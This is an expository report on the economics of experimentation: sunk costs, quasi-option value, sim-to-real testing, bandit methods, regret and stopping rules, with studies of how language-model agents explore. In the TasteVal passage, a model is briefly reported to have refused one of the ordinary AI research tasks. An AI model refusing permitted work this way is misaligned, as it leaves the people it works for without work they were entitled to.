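Rao presents these limits as best cases, and real laboratories are far from them. At room temperature the minimum energy is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a kilowatt-hour could in principle be enough for about 10²⁷ bits. The formula therefore doesn't help estimate the price of a plate. But its upper limit still applies to ordinary budgets, because a laboratory's remaining uncertainty about a question limits how much it can learn, however much it spends.

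### Accounting errors

Suppose a laboratory runs twenty plates at $500 each, and only the last gives a usable recipe. The accounts may list the recipe at $10,000. That is a fair figure for the whole search, but the next plate will still cost $500. Charging every failure to the one success also hides any other use the failures had. If another team canceled an expensive order because of three of the failed plates, part of those plates' cost should be charged to that decision.

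The $9,500 spent on nineteen failed plates is a sunk cost. The laboratory can't recover it by running a twentieth plate or by stopping, so it isn't a reason to do either. The failures do matter as evidence. Suppose there was a 50% chance at the start that this family of recipes contained something useful and that, if it did, one recipe in ten would work. Nineteen independent failures lower the 50% to 12%, so the next plate has about a 1.2% chance of success. Taken on its own, that plate is worth $500 only if a usable recipe is worth more than about $42,000.

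People can also count the same lesson twice. When the $500 plate fails and the company cancels its production line, the company saves $200,000. Adding this to the $20,000 that the test was worth beforehand would be double counting, because the $20,000 is the same saving multiplied by its 10% chance. People make a similar mistake if they include the lesson in V and also subtract it from the cost of failure. It is also wrong to credit the full saving to each of two plates that failed for the same reason, because the second saves nothing once the first has stopped the production line.

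The most tempting measure of an automated laboratory is probably its cost per success. Suppose two laboratories each spend $50,000 on 100 plates:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 10 |
| Decisions improved | 2 | 12 |
| Cost per success | $833 | $5,000 |
| Cost per decision improved | $25,000 | $4,167 |

Laboratory A looks six times cheaper by cost per success but six times more expensive by cost per decision improved. It could lower its cost per success further by running only plates it already knows will succeed. In Kanke's study of language-processing experiments, a sound success took about three experiments and an informative result fewer than two, although not every informative result improves a decision. Cost per decision improved is a rough measure, since it counts a $200 saving the same as a $200,000 one. Where the laboratory can estimate the gains,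 it should add them up and subtract the total cost.

### Irreversible losses

A laboratory can make up for most of the costs described so far by spending more money. Economists have a separate concept for actions that permanently remove choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year introduced what is now called *quasi-option value*. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of land that nobody could later restore. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more by waiting.

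Suppose a laboratory could use up its last vial of a rare sample today on a test worth 30. There is a 20% chance that within a year someone will find a use for the vial worth 100, and otherwise the laboratory can still run the original test. A laboratory that ignores the chance to learn compares 30 with 20% of 100 and runs the test. A laboratory that waits gets 100 with a probability of 0.2 and 30 with a probability of 0.8, which averages 44. The difference of 14 is the quasi-option value. Using the vial today therefore makes sense only if a result today is worth at least 14 more than the same result in a year. This is why an action that closes off options needs a higher return, even when nobody involved dislikes risk.

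Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. The oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico were in a similar position, because they could learn from a neighbor's well while they waited. An exploratory trial usually differs because the trial itself produces the information. If nobody will learn anything about a glacier's underside until a vehicle goes there, waiting has no quasi-option value and only delays the answer. A smaller, reversible trial may still answer part of the question first, as when the light walking robot tested the sand before the heavier rover crossed it.

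A system can't use what it learns from a failure that leaves it with no later choices to make. Suppose a rover has ten sites still to visit, each worth 20, and takes a shortcut with a 10% chance of trapping it. If it gets stuck, it loses the full 200. What it learned might have added 5 to the value of each remaining site, but it can no longer visit any of them.

Another vehicle could use the lesson if the evidence survived, but the lost submarine Ran left very little for its replacement.

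The expected loss from a dangerous trial also depends on its timing. It is 20 if the rover takes the shortcut before visiting the ten sites, but if the rover visits them all first, it has no sites left to lose. Dangerous trials therefore belong late in a mission, unless running them early would improve the rest of the mission by more than it adds to the expected loss.

### When to move from a simulator to real trials

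A simulator avoids most irreversible losses, because restarting a simulated rover takes almost no resources. But it never matches the real world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of these mismatches, warns that a robot's control program can perform very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Beyond some point, running more simulated trials improves knowledge of the simulator but not of the real world.

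*Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer of Robotic Fabric Manipulation Policies* (2022) tested rules for when to stop training a cloth-smoothing robot in simulation. The rules tracked the robot's simulated performance and how uncertain its program was, and ended training when these measures reached a set level or stopped changing much. The measures corresponded well with performance on the physical robot, and stopping early saved training time.

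A simulator that was once accurate can also go out of date. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (earlier titled *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*), Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) asked what a company should do when this happens. In their main example, a company with a fleet of vending machines uses past sales to build a simulator that recommends how much to stock in each machine, but demand then changes.

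The company can keep updating its simulator from ordinary sales, which costs little. But ordinary sales provide evidence only about the orders it places. If a machine always gets ten cans and sells out, the records show that ten cans sold, but not whether fifteen would have. To find out, the company has to put fifteen cans in a real machine and risk having some left over.

Parikh and colleagues prove that a real test can improve on this updating in two situations. In the first, several explanations fit the ordinary data but imply different best actions, so the company may be stuck with a worse one. In the second, the world is still changing and the updates lag behind. If the ordinary data already determine the best action, a test adds expense without improving the decision. If nothing has changed since the company built its simulator, testing cannot improve on the simulator's recommendations.

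The loss from never testing can grow quickly. In one example, an unused option improves by a fixed amount each day it goes unused, as a fishing ground might recover while boats stay away. Suppose its daily return rises by $1 each day and has just matched the current option's. Over the next 100 days, the best plan is to switch after 50 days, when the unused option is $50 a day better, which gains about $2,500. Over 200 days, the best plan gains about $10,000. Doubling the time quadruples the loss to a company that never switches. Updating the simulator does not help, because results from the option in use do not reflect the change.

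Nobody can find such a hidden change for free, however. If each try of the unused option costs at least p when nothing has changed, the expected cost in that case is at least

p × (1 − false-alarm rate − chance of missing a real change)

If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the chance of missing a real change is 20%, and each trial costs at least $100, the expected cost is at least $75. A company that wants a good chance of noticing a change has to accept this cost even if no change occurs.

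Before running a test, the company can estimate the return it would forgo by simulating the coming weeks with and without the test and taking the difference. The real cost may be higher, because the simulator may be out of date.

The team simulated 999 machines over 1,024 days and compared several strategies' profits with the profit from following the original simulator throughout. When overstocking cost little, no strategy gained more than about 3%. When it was expensive and demand had changed at only a few machines, updating from ordinary sales usually gained 12% to 18% if the change was hidden, and real tests were unnecessary. Tests helped most when overstocking was expensive and a hidden change had spread to many machines. In that case, randomized tests on a sample of machines, with a cap on the tests' simulated price, had a median gain of 72%, compared with 51% for updating alone. Two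 strategies that could try unusual orders at any machine on any day gained 50% and 35%.

The difference was much larger when demand had not changed. The capped tests cost about 2% of profits, close to their simulated cost. Of the two strategies without a cap, one lost 16% to 30% of profits and the other lost 87% to 96%. Parikh and colleagues also gave each strategy a limited cash balance and declared it bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative balance. The uncapped strategies went bankrupt most often, after which they could no longer profit from anything they had learned.

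The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating the price, but when many machines had changed, picking tests at random from the same list worked about as well as using the simulator to choose them. All these figures come from one simulated business, so the points at which testing becomes worthwhile may be quite different elsewhere. For example, when demand changed back every 256 days, testing's lead over updating fell to 2% in a fleet of 27 machines.

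A laboratory can keep using its simulator after it starts real trials. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) combines the two kinds of data and reports results at least as good as those from real data alone, even when the simulator is badly biased. A control variate corrects for luck in the real trials. The laboratory simulates the trials it has run and compares the results with the simulator's average over thousands of runs. If the simulated results are above that average, the real trials were probably easy, so the laboratory lowers the real average. An error that makes every simulated result too high by the same amount cancels out in the comparison. If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.8 and simulated runs cost almost nothing, 36 real trials give as precise an average as 100 would without the simulator.

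## Exploration and exploitation

Every day, the company with the vending machines has to choose between its usual orders, which earn the most as far as it knows, and different ones that might earn more. Statisticians call a repeated choice like this a *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out, plays one each round, sees only what that machine pays, and tries to win the most money overall. *Exploitation* means playing the machine that looks best so far, and *exploration* means playing another one to learn about it.

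In the earlier factory example, a trial's value came from a single decision made after the result. In a bandit problem, the result can improve every later round, so the value of exploring is the sum of the information's value over all those rounds. A trial worth running in the first week of a project may therefore not be worth running in the last, when fewer rounds remain to use the result.

### One try of an unknown option

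Suppose a laboratory knows from a long record that one recipe works 55% of the time. It also has a new recipe whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so its expected success rate is 50%. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, trying the new recipe once instead of the old one lowers the expected result by 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05.

With a uniform prior, the expected success rate after s successes and f failures is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). A success on the first trial raises it from 50% to 67%, and a failure lowers it to 33%.

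| | First try succeeds | First try fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Expected success rate of the new recipe | 67% | 33% |
| Best choice afterwards | New recipe | Known recipe |
| Gain per later round, if the plan was to keep the known recipe | 0.117 | 0 |
| Gain per later round, if the plan was to adopt the new recipe | 0 | 0.217 |

A laboratory that would otherwise keep the known recipe gains 0.117 in each later round if the try succeeds, and nothing if it fails. The try is therefore worth about 0.058 per later round, and with m later rounds

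net gain = m × 0.058 − 0.05

With two rounds in total, the net gain from exploring is only 0.008, because just one round follows. With ten rounds, the net gain is 0.475.

As in the factory example, the failure has value only to a laboratory that had planned to adopt the new recipe. Such a laboratory averages 0.50 per round if it ignores the result of the first try, and 0.608 in the later rounds if it goes back to the known recipe after a failure. Acting on the failure therefore adds 0.108 per later round.

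A laboratory can do better still if it keeps learning after the first try. The best plan for ten rounds gains 0.59 over using the known recipe throughout. Under this plan, the laboratory gives up on the new recipe if the first try fails, and otherwise continues until it has had as many failures as successes.

### Four methods for choosing

Finding the best plan by working backwards from the last round is easy with one unknown option and ten rounds, but with more options and rounds the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes and Powell, 2020), a tutorial for scientists, compares several practical methods. Four of them appear often in work on automated experiments.

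**The Gittins index.** In 1974 John Gittins and a colleague published the first workable exact solution for a large class of bandit problems. Imagine that the owner of a slot machine charges a fee for each play, and that the player may quit at any time. The machine's index is the highest fee at which playing is still worthwhile:

index = max over stopping rules of E[discounted payoffs until stopping] / E[discounted number of plays until stopping]

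"Discounted" means that a payoff one round later counts for a fraction γ of the same payoff now. The player calculates each option's index separately and chooses the option with the highest index. This is the best policy if the rounds continue indefinitely, the options are unrelated, and an option changes only when the player tries it.

With γ = 0.9, the new recipe has an index of 0.70, although its expected success rate is only 0.50. The extra 0.20 reflects the freedom to quit after failures and continue after successes. Since 0.70 is higher than 0.55, the laboratory should try it. For measurements with normally distributed noise, Reyes and Powell write the index as

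θ + σ_W × Γ(σ / σ_W, γ)

where θ is the current estimate of the option's payoff, σ is the uncertainty in that estimate, σ_W is the noise of one measurement, and Γ is a function that takes some effort to compute. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which grows with the decision-maker's patience.

**Upper confidence bounds.** Computer scientists often use a simpler bonus. After n rounds, an option that the system has tried N times gets the score

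θ + c × √(ln n / N)

and the system picks the highest. The bonus shrinks each time the system tries the option and slowly grows while it tries others. A common version called UCB1, for payoffs between 0 and 1, sets c to √2 and tries every unknown option once at the start.

UCB1 needs many trials. If the new recipe never worked, UCB1 would still choose it in nine of the first ten rounds (giving the known recipe no bonus, since its success rate is certain). Over 10,000 rounds, however, it would choose the useless recipe only about 60 times. Reyes and Powell consider the method poorly suited to expensive experiments and better suited to problems like choosing which advertisement to show on a website.

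In **Thompson sampling**, the system draws one random value for each option from its posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. The chance of picking an option equals the probability that it is the best one. The new recipe has a 45% chance of being better than the known one, so the system tries it 45% of the time. This falls to 20% after one failure and 9% after two. Reyes and Powell think nobody should let a random draw choose an experiment that takes days and costs thousands of dollars, though the method could work well for fast robotic laboratories.

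**The knowledge gradient.** This method uses the value of a trial directly. For each possible experiment x it computes

ν(x) = E[payoff of the best-looking option after trying x] − payoff of the best-looking option now

If only the final choice matters, the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest ν. If results along the way count too, it picks the highest value of

θ + m × ν

where m is the number of rounds left after this one. With ten rounds, the new recipe scores 0.50 + 9 × 0.058 = 1.03, and the known recipe scores 0.55 because trying it teaches nothing. In the last round m is zero, so the laboratory simply picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

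A single failure affects the four scores very differently:

| Score of the new recipe | Untried | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gittins index (γ = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| UCB1, after two rounds | Must try | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| Thompson sampling, chance of choosing it | 45% | 20% | 70% |
| Knowledge gradient, per later round | 0.058 | 0 | 0.017 |

The knowledge gradient of zero is misleading because the basic method accounts for only the next trial. After one failure, a single success would raise the new recipe's expected success rate only to 50%, which is still below 55%, so the next trial cannot change the laboratory's choice. Two successes in a row would raise it to 60% and change the choice, but the basic method stops testing the recipe even with a thousand rounds left.

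Reyes and Powell warn that this is almost certain to happen when an experiment can only succeed or fail, and compare it to judging a baseball player on one turn at bat. To avoid it, they compute the value of k repeats for several choices of k, divide each by k, and use the highest average. For the new recipe after one failure, the highest average is 0.004 per later round, at k = 2. That is enough to justify another try when more than about 50 rounds remain.

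All four methods assume that the options stay available, which is often untrue for a rover. Furlong also studied a robot that comes across rocks one at a time and must either sample the rock in front of it or drive on in search of a better one. With his method, the robot chose better samples when sampling used a lot of resources, and it didn't pass up opportunities when sampling used few.

### What an experiment would teach if it failed

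Reyes and Powell observe that scientists tend to run the experiment they think most likely to succeed. They suggest drawing two maps of the possible settings, such as temperature and concentration. One shows the expected result at each setting, and the other shows the value of the information from running the experiment there. Since most experiments fail, they advise scientists drawn to the peak of the first map to ask how much they would learn from a failure there. In their example, the second map shows that they would learn very little.

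Asking about failed experiments corrects a common bias, but asking only about them would be a mistake, because a success can also change the plan.

The peak of the second map can also be a poor choice. When a laboratory is fitting a curve, the most informative measurements are usually at the extremes, just as the slope of a line is easier to judge from its two ends. But at very high temperatures, molecules may break down or other reactions may begin, so the assumed curve may no longer apply. Such experiments can also be hard to run. Reyes and Powell therefore let the scientist look at both maps and make the final choice.

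A failed experiment provides more information when the options are related. In one drug-discovery project, a team could attach different groups of atoms to a base molecule in about 100,000 combinations, but could test only 40 or 50. So few tests would have added almost nothing to a lookup table with a separate entry for each molecule. The team instead estimated how much each group of atoms contributes, so one failed molecule lowered the estimates for thousands of others that shared its parts.

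### Two ways of counting regret

Whether to explore more or less depends on who bears the cost of poor trials. Suppose the best option has an average payoff of μ*. *Cumulative regret* adds up the shortfall in every round:

R = sum over rounds of (μ* − average payoff of the option tried)

*Simple regret* counts only the final recommendation:

r = μ* − average payoff of the option recommended at the end

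Cumulative regret and simple regret are both calculated from average payoffs rather than actual results. Trying an option that turns out to be inferior therefore adds to cumulative regret even if the attempt succeeds, while a failed attempt with the best option adds nothing. Attempts with inferior options add nothing to simple regret, however many there are.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference between cumulative and simple regret with medicine and cosmetics. Cumulative regret is the right measure in a trial for a severe disease, because every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it. Simple regret is the right measure for a company testing face creams, because the company cares only about the quality of the cream it eventually sells. Most wells on an automated laboratory's plates are like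 the face cream tests, since a failed well costs about as much as a successful one. A rover's risky drives and a shop's experiments on its customers are more like the medical trial.

The two aims conflict. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a method guarantees expected cumulative regret of at most a constant times some function ε(n) after n rounds, then with three or more options that each succeed or fail at different rates, some arrangement of those options gives

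expected simple regret ≥ (Δ / 2) × e^(−D × ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the options. A tighter guarantee on cumulative regret makes ε(n) smaller, and so makes the minimum simple regret larger.

Keeping cumulative regret low means trying options that look bad very few times. With the best methods, the number of these tries grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Suppose the best option succeeds 60% of the time. If a system tries it only seven times in 1,000 rounds, which is about the logarithm of 1,000, there is a 0.16% chance that every try fails and the system wrongly dismisses it. If the system instead splits its rounds evenly among three options, it tries the best one 333 times, and the chance that every try fails is essentially zero. The even split makes the final choice much safer but uses two-thirds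 of the rounds on inferior options.

This result concerns large numbers of trials. Bubeck and colleagues show that with few or moderately many rounds, methods designed for low cumulative regret can also make better final choices than splitting the trials evenly among the options. These methods concentrate trials on the leading options, where a mistake is most likely. A laboratory with money for 50 experiments therefore shouldn't take the theorem as a reason to test everything equally.

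Reyes and Powell add a practical reason to care about results along the way even when only the final design counts. Methods that ignore those results tend to choose the extreme experiments described above, so the laboratory may learn less than calculated.

### Stopping while still wrong

A learner who follows the best possible policy can still settle on the worse option for good. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 with a model of a shop that can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how often customers will buy at each. Even if the shop experiments optimally, given that it values future profits less than present ones, it has a positive probability of ending up charging the less profitable price forever. Two shops facing the same demand may settle on different prices because their first few customers behaved differently.

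The same thing can happen with the two recipes. With γ = 0.9, one failure lowers the new recipe's Gittins index to 0.50, below the known recipe's 0.55. The laboratory returns to the known recipe and never has a reason to try the new one again, because using the known recipe gives no information about the new one. There is still a 20% chance that the new recipe is better.

Stopping is still the right decision for this laboratory. A second try would lose 0.217 on average, and the gains if the recipe turned out to be good would arrive too late to make up for that. A more patient laboratory, such as one that has a hundred rounds and values them all equally, should try the new recipe again after the first failure.

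Stopping after one failed try may be sensible in a short project and a serious mistake in a long one, so an outsider can't tell from the record alone whether a system gave up too early. For the same reason, a well-run laboratory's decision to abandon an option is weak evidence that the option is bad, especially for anyone planning a longer project.

Never exploring is much worse than mistakenly abandoning a good recipe after one failure, which loses only about 0.015 per round. A purely greedy laboratory would never try the new recipe, because 0.50 is less than 0.55, and it would lose about 0.10 per round on average compared with a laboratory that knew which recipe was better.

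### Language models that settle too early

Language models choose experiments in many current research agents, and several groups have tested them on simple bandit problems. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 rounds to find the best of several buttons. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 65% of them on average, and with twenty buttons, the largest tried 45%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten rounds and stayed with the best they had found.

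The largest model could usually work out which button to press, but it usually didn't press it. When told to write out a UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them, it identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried.

The most effective remedy was simply to make the models try every button once at the start, which brought the largest model close to UCB's results. Training the smaller models on the rewards from bandit problems also made them explore more, particularly when they got a bonus for each new button they tried. The models are small and old, and 50 rounds are too few for twenty buttons, as Schmied and colleagues acknowledge.

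Large models also commit early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models hand arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model usually committed to one assistant within a few rounds and used it for nearly all of the 50 questions. In many runs, they committed to the less accurate assistant.

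Some wrong choices are unavoidable in this test, because even after each assistant had answered 25 questions, the worse one would be tied or ahead about 28% of the time. The models erred by settling on one assistant after a few questions and never checking that choice again. Choi and colleagues prove that always choosing the assistant with the best record so far can produce regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Here, being stuck with the worse assistant means an average of 100 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions.

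The wording of a problem also affects how much models explore. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on repeated choices among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. On its regret scale, always picking the worst option scores 1. With random strings as labels, Qwen3-32B scored about 0.15, the same as UCB1. When the worst option was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the problem. These labels had much less effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose regret was between 0.17 and 0.27. A laboratory that calls a candidate "improved catalyst" may bias its agent in the same way.

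The models also explored much more when the options' average rewards were −25, −50 and −75, even though the gaps between the options had not changed. Whether a laboratory scores a failure as zero or as a negative number could therefore affect how soon its agent tries something else.

Training can increase or reduce exploration. Schmied and colleagues increased it by training their models on bandit problems, where exploring helps. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports the opposite effect from training on ordinary tasks. When left free to explore a set of simulated environments, the small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the important places and objects before it was trained to complete tasks, and 18.8% afterward. Lower regret after training doesn't prove that a model explores better, because a greedy policy can score well in a short test when its early favorite is good enough, as it often is.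 *When Greedy Wins* (2025) examines this problem by comparing what trained models do with the choices of UCB and greedy policies.

### Testing new candidates or checking old ones

A laboratory agent also has to decide how often to repeat a promising measurement. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, built a simulated search for the best protein variant, with 160,000 candidates and 60 measurements. Of the measurements, 15% failed and returned nothing, and the rest were off by about 7%. At the end, the agent nominated one candidate, which the researchers scored on its true value.

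Simple regret is the gap between the best candidate that exists and the one the agent nominated. It is the sum of two losses. The *exploration loss* is the gap between the best candidate that exists and the best one the agent measured. The *selection loss* is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it nominated.

The agents were compared with a fixed "guessing rule", which in each round remeasured its current best candidate a set number of times and used its other measurements to test untried variants of it. The researchers chose that number with hindsight, an advantage the models did not have. The agents worked on an artificial set of candidates, where many of the best are nearly equal, and on real data for a protein called GB1, with the names scrambled so that no model could recall the answer. The best candidate in each set has a value of 8.76.

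| | Repeats, artificial set | Value of final pick | Repeats, GB1 | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The first three models in the table spent most of their budget remeasuring the same candidates. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per run, though they chose well among those they had measured. In contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as widely as the guessing rule on the artificial set, but often nominated a candidate that had one lucky reading.

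The right number of repeat measurements depends on the problem. On GB1, the best candidates differ by much more than the measurement error, so one reading usually ranks them correctly and repeats are mostly wasted. On the artificial set, the top ten candidates are so close that some repeats are worthwhile.

Karim and Keon also tested why the first three models repeated so much. Giving them a summary of past readings or a description of how good candidates cluster barely changed their behavior. Giving them a list of ten untried candidates sharply reduced the repeats, and on GB1 it raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. The models seem to have repeated measurements because they had run out of viable new candidates, since the simulator rejected most of the new ones they named.

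Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistake was harder to correct. Using the last round to recheck its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of its selection loss, because by then it had dozens of candidates with a single reading each. The agents in this study had no tools or notes beyond their measurement history, so a better-equipped agent might do better.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

The strongest evidence that AI systems can explore well comes from *TasteVal*, which compares models with human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and adjusting models to human preferences. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed AI system writes and runs the code. The 24 experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. Only the score of the final submission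 counts, so a failed experiment uses processor time but carries no other penalty.

The main measure is the computing time that the best human attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed less than half the computing time. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and most of the uncertainty comes from large differences between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

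Part of this ability is knowing which experiments to skip because their results are predictable. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results. The latest models' accuracy was about halfway between that of guessing the previous score and the best that random variation allows.

The models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much scores vary by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

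All eight tasks give reliable feedback, usually in less than ten minutes, so a failing approach shows up quickly. In a variant of four tasks, the scoring method was hidden and the models had to build their own measure of progress. This roughly halved the efficiency of both models tested, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5, although with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

Research without an agreed score is harder still, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied stopped exploring far too early in such research. One agent, working on the personalities that language models adopt, planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. The first method gave some encouraging results, so the agent dropped the other two and finished exploring after five hours. The researchers had seen similar behavior in earlier runs and had told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours. However,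 they also let a second AI system waive this rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

The order of the tests made things worse because both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first and rejected them after small, weak tests. An agent that works this way tends to end up with its least interesting idea, even if one of the earlier ones was right. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of returning to an approach they had abandoned. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same problems.

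## Budgets, failure limits and when to stop

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up on ideas after one weak test. Other systems make the opposite mistake and keep testing ideas that cannot work. Organizations try to prevent both errors with rules about when a system must stop, and four kinds are common.

| Rule | How it works | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Stop when the money, tokens or hours run out | What the spending has taught, and how close the goal is |
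| Failure cap | Stop when the number of failures reaches a limit | What each failure cost and why it happened |
| Ban on failures | Run only trials that are almost certain not to fail | Anything that lies beyond a risky trial |
| Belief rule | Stop when the goal looks too unlikely to justify the next trial | Anything left out of the estimates, such as lessons for other projects |

An outsider can check a cap or a ban from the accounts alone. But the belief rule requires someone to estimate the odds of success, and a person who wants the project to continue has a reason to overstate them.

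### Stopping on belief

Suppose a laboratory is looking for a recipe that meets some target, and does not know whether any recipe can. Let p be the prior probability that the goal is feasible, and s the chance that each trial succeeds if it is. If the goal is feasible, n trials in a row all fail with probability (1 − s)^n. If it is not feasible, they are certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goal is feasible after n failures is

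belief = p(1 − s)^n / (p(1 − s)^n + 1 − p)

The next trial succeeds with probability belief × s, so it is worth running as long as

belief > cost of a trial / (s × prize)

If p = 0.5, s = 0.2, the prize is 100 and each trial costs 5, the laboratory should continue while its belief is above 5 / (0.2 × 100), or 25%.

| Failures so far | Belief that the goal is feasible | Average gain from the next trial, after its cost |
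|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 44% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 39% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 34% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 29% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 24.7% | −0.1 |

The laboratory should stop after the fifth failure. It only needs to look one trial ahead, unlike in the earlier example of the two recipes, because one success wins the prize. Each failure also makes the next trial less attractive than the last, so once a trial is not worth running, no later one will be.

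Many engineers fix the number of trials in advance instead, which *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of methods for adjusting machines automatically, describes as common practice. The example shows what a badly chosen number costs:

| | Stop after 3 failures | Stop after 5 | Stop after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the prize | 24% | 34% | 45% |
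| Average spending | 13.6 | 20.9 | 36.2 |
| Average net gain | 10.8 | 12.7 | 8.5 |

A cap of three gives up 1.9, or about 15% of the possible gain, while a cap of ten wastes 4.2, or a third of that gain. The extra successes under a cap of ten cost 15 and are worth 11 on average, but a manager who counts only successes would still prefer that cap because it has the highest success rate.

Being slightly wrong hardly matters. Stopping after four failures or after seven still gains about 12.1. But the right number varies a great deal between projects. With the same prize and cost, the laboratory should stop after this many failures:

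| | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | Do not start | Do not start | 2 |
| p = 0.5 | Breaks even on the first trial | 5 | 4 |
| p = 0.8 | 14 | 12 | 6 |

A higher p, the initial probability that the goal is feasible, always justifies at least as many trials. A higher s, the chance that a trial succeeds if the goal is feasible, makes each trial more likely to succeed but also makes each failure stronger evidence that the goal is infeasible. If p and s are both 50%, four failures are enough to justify giving up. An organization that sets one failure cap for all its projects will therefore stop some far too early and let others run far too long.

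With fixed values of p and s, the belief rule is equivalent to a cap of five failures, or 25 units of money. It differs from a fixed cap when the laboratory learns something else along the way. Suppose the first three trials failed, two of them because a pump broke. Those two failures are not evidence about the recipe, so belief is 44% rather than 34%, and the laboratory should be willing to accept four more valid failures. Under a cap of three failures, it would have closed the project.

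The formula also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, but first attempts rarely have the same chance as later ones. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran an automated research system in more than ten fields and describe its faults in *AGON*. One fault was dropping a research direction after the first negative result, when a bug was the more likely cause. If a first attempt at a feasible idea works only 2% of the time, its failure should lower the estimated chance that the idea is feasible from 50% to 49.5%. The paper gives examples of this fault but not its frequency.

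### What a spending cap does

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a token cap in a controlled experiment, reported in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* A small open model tried to repair 136 faulty programs, four times each. In some runs it had only enough tokens for about two attempts. In others its only limit was a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

The cap lowered the share of runs that ended in a working program from 73.5% to 53.5%, and reduced the tokens spent per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. Without the cap, a run used about 9,500 more tokens on average and was 20 percentage points more likely to succeed, so each extra repair took about 47,000 tokens, which the per-repair averages don't show. The cap makes sense if a repair is worth less than that. A quarter of the uncapped runs reached the hidden ceiling, and those runs probably used most of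 the extra tokens. A rule that could identify them early would have saved many of those tokens while losing fewer repairs than the cap did.

Nabi and colleagues also tested whether an agent spends better if it knows its budget. Under the same cap, runs that opened with a sentence stating the budget succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 60.7% for runs that opened with an irrelevant sentence of similar length and 53.5% for runs with no extra sentence. Stating the budget would have seemed to help if the test had not included the irrelevant sentence as a placebo. A running countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than an irrelevant message at each turn. The tasks were short, and the model was far weaker than current ones.

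Agents that do respond to a stated budget may use it all up. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searched for answers using a source that kept failing, and the evidence had little to do with when they stopped. When they knew they had eight actions, they typically answered at the eighth. With sixteen, they typically answered at the sixteenth, made about twice as many calls to the failing source, and succeeded no more often.

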